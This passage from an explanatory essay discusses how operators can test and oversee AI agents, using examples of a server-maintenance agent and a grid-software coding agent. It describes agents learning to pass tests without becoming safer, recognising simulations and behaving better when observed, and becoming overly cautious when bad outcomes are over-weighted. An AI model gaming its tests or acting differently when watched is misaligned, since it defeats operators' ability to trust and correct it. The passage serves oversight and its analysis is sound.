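But the outages have to appear in the training data. A batch of 100 episodes without checks has only a 14% chance of containing one, so most batches would show no downside to skipping the checks. The developer can add extra outages to the simulator and correct for the higher frequency, but only for the kinds of outage that somebody has thought of. Putting too much weight on bad outcomes also makes an agent too cautious, as happened with the gas-trading agents.

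### Running the agent through a disaster

Stress tests may transfer to AI better than the other remedies. To stress-test Lo's second fund, an inspector would have needed the manager's secret trading rule. The operator of an AI agent has the equivalent of that rule, because it can run a copy of the agent through a long simulated fall in prices and see what the copy buys. For the maintenance agent, the operator could break a server in a randomly chosen week and see whether the backups restore. It could repeat this thousands of times without harming anyone.

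These tests become less reliable if the agent also trains on them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent maximising almost any fixed score based on outcomes would end in catastrophe, because no practical score contains enough information about what people want. That conclusion depends on strong assumptions about the agent and its environment. Even without those assumptions, an agent scored on a set of tests may learn to pass them without making the grid any safer.

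The operator can reduce this danger by keeping some simulated disasters out of training and changing them often. The agent might still recognise a simulation and behave better in it than on the real systems, so the operator should also run surprise checks on those systems, such as restoring a randomly chosen backup each week. These checks cost money and nearly always find nothing wrong, so an agent told to cut costs shouldn't decide whether they continue.
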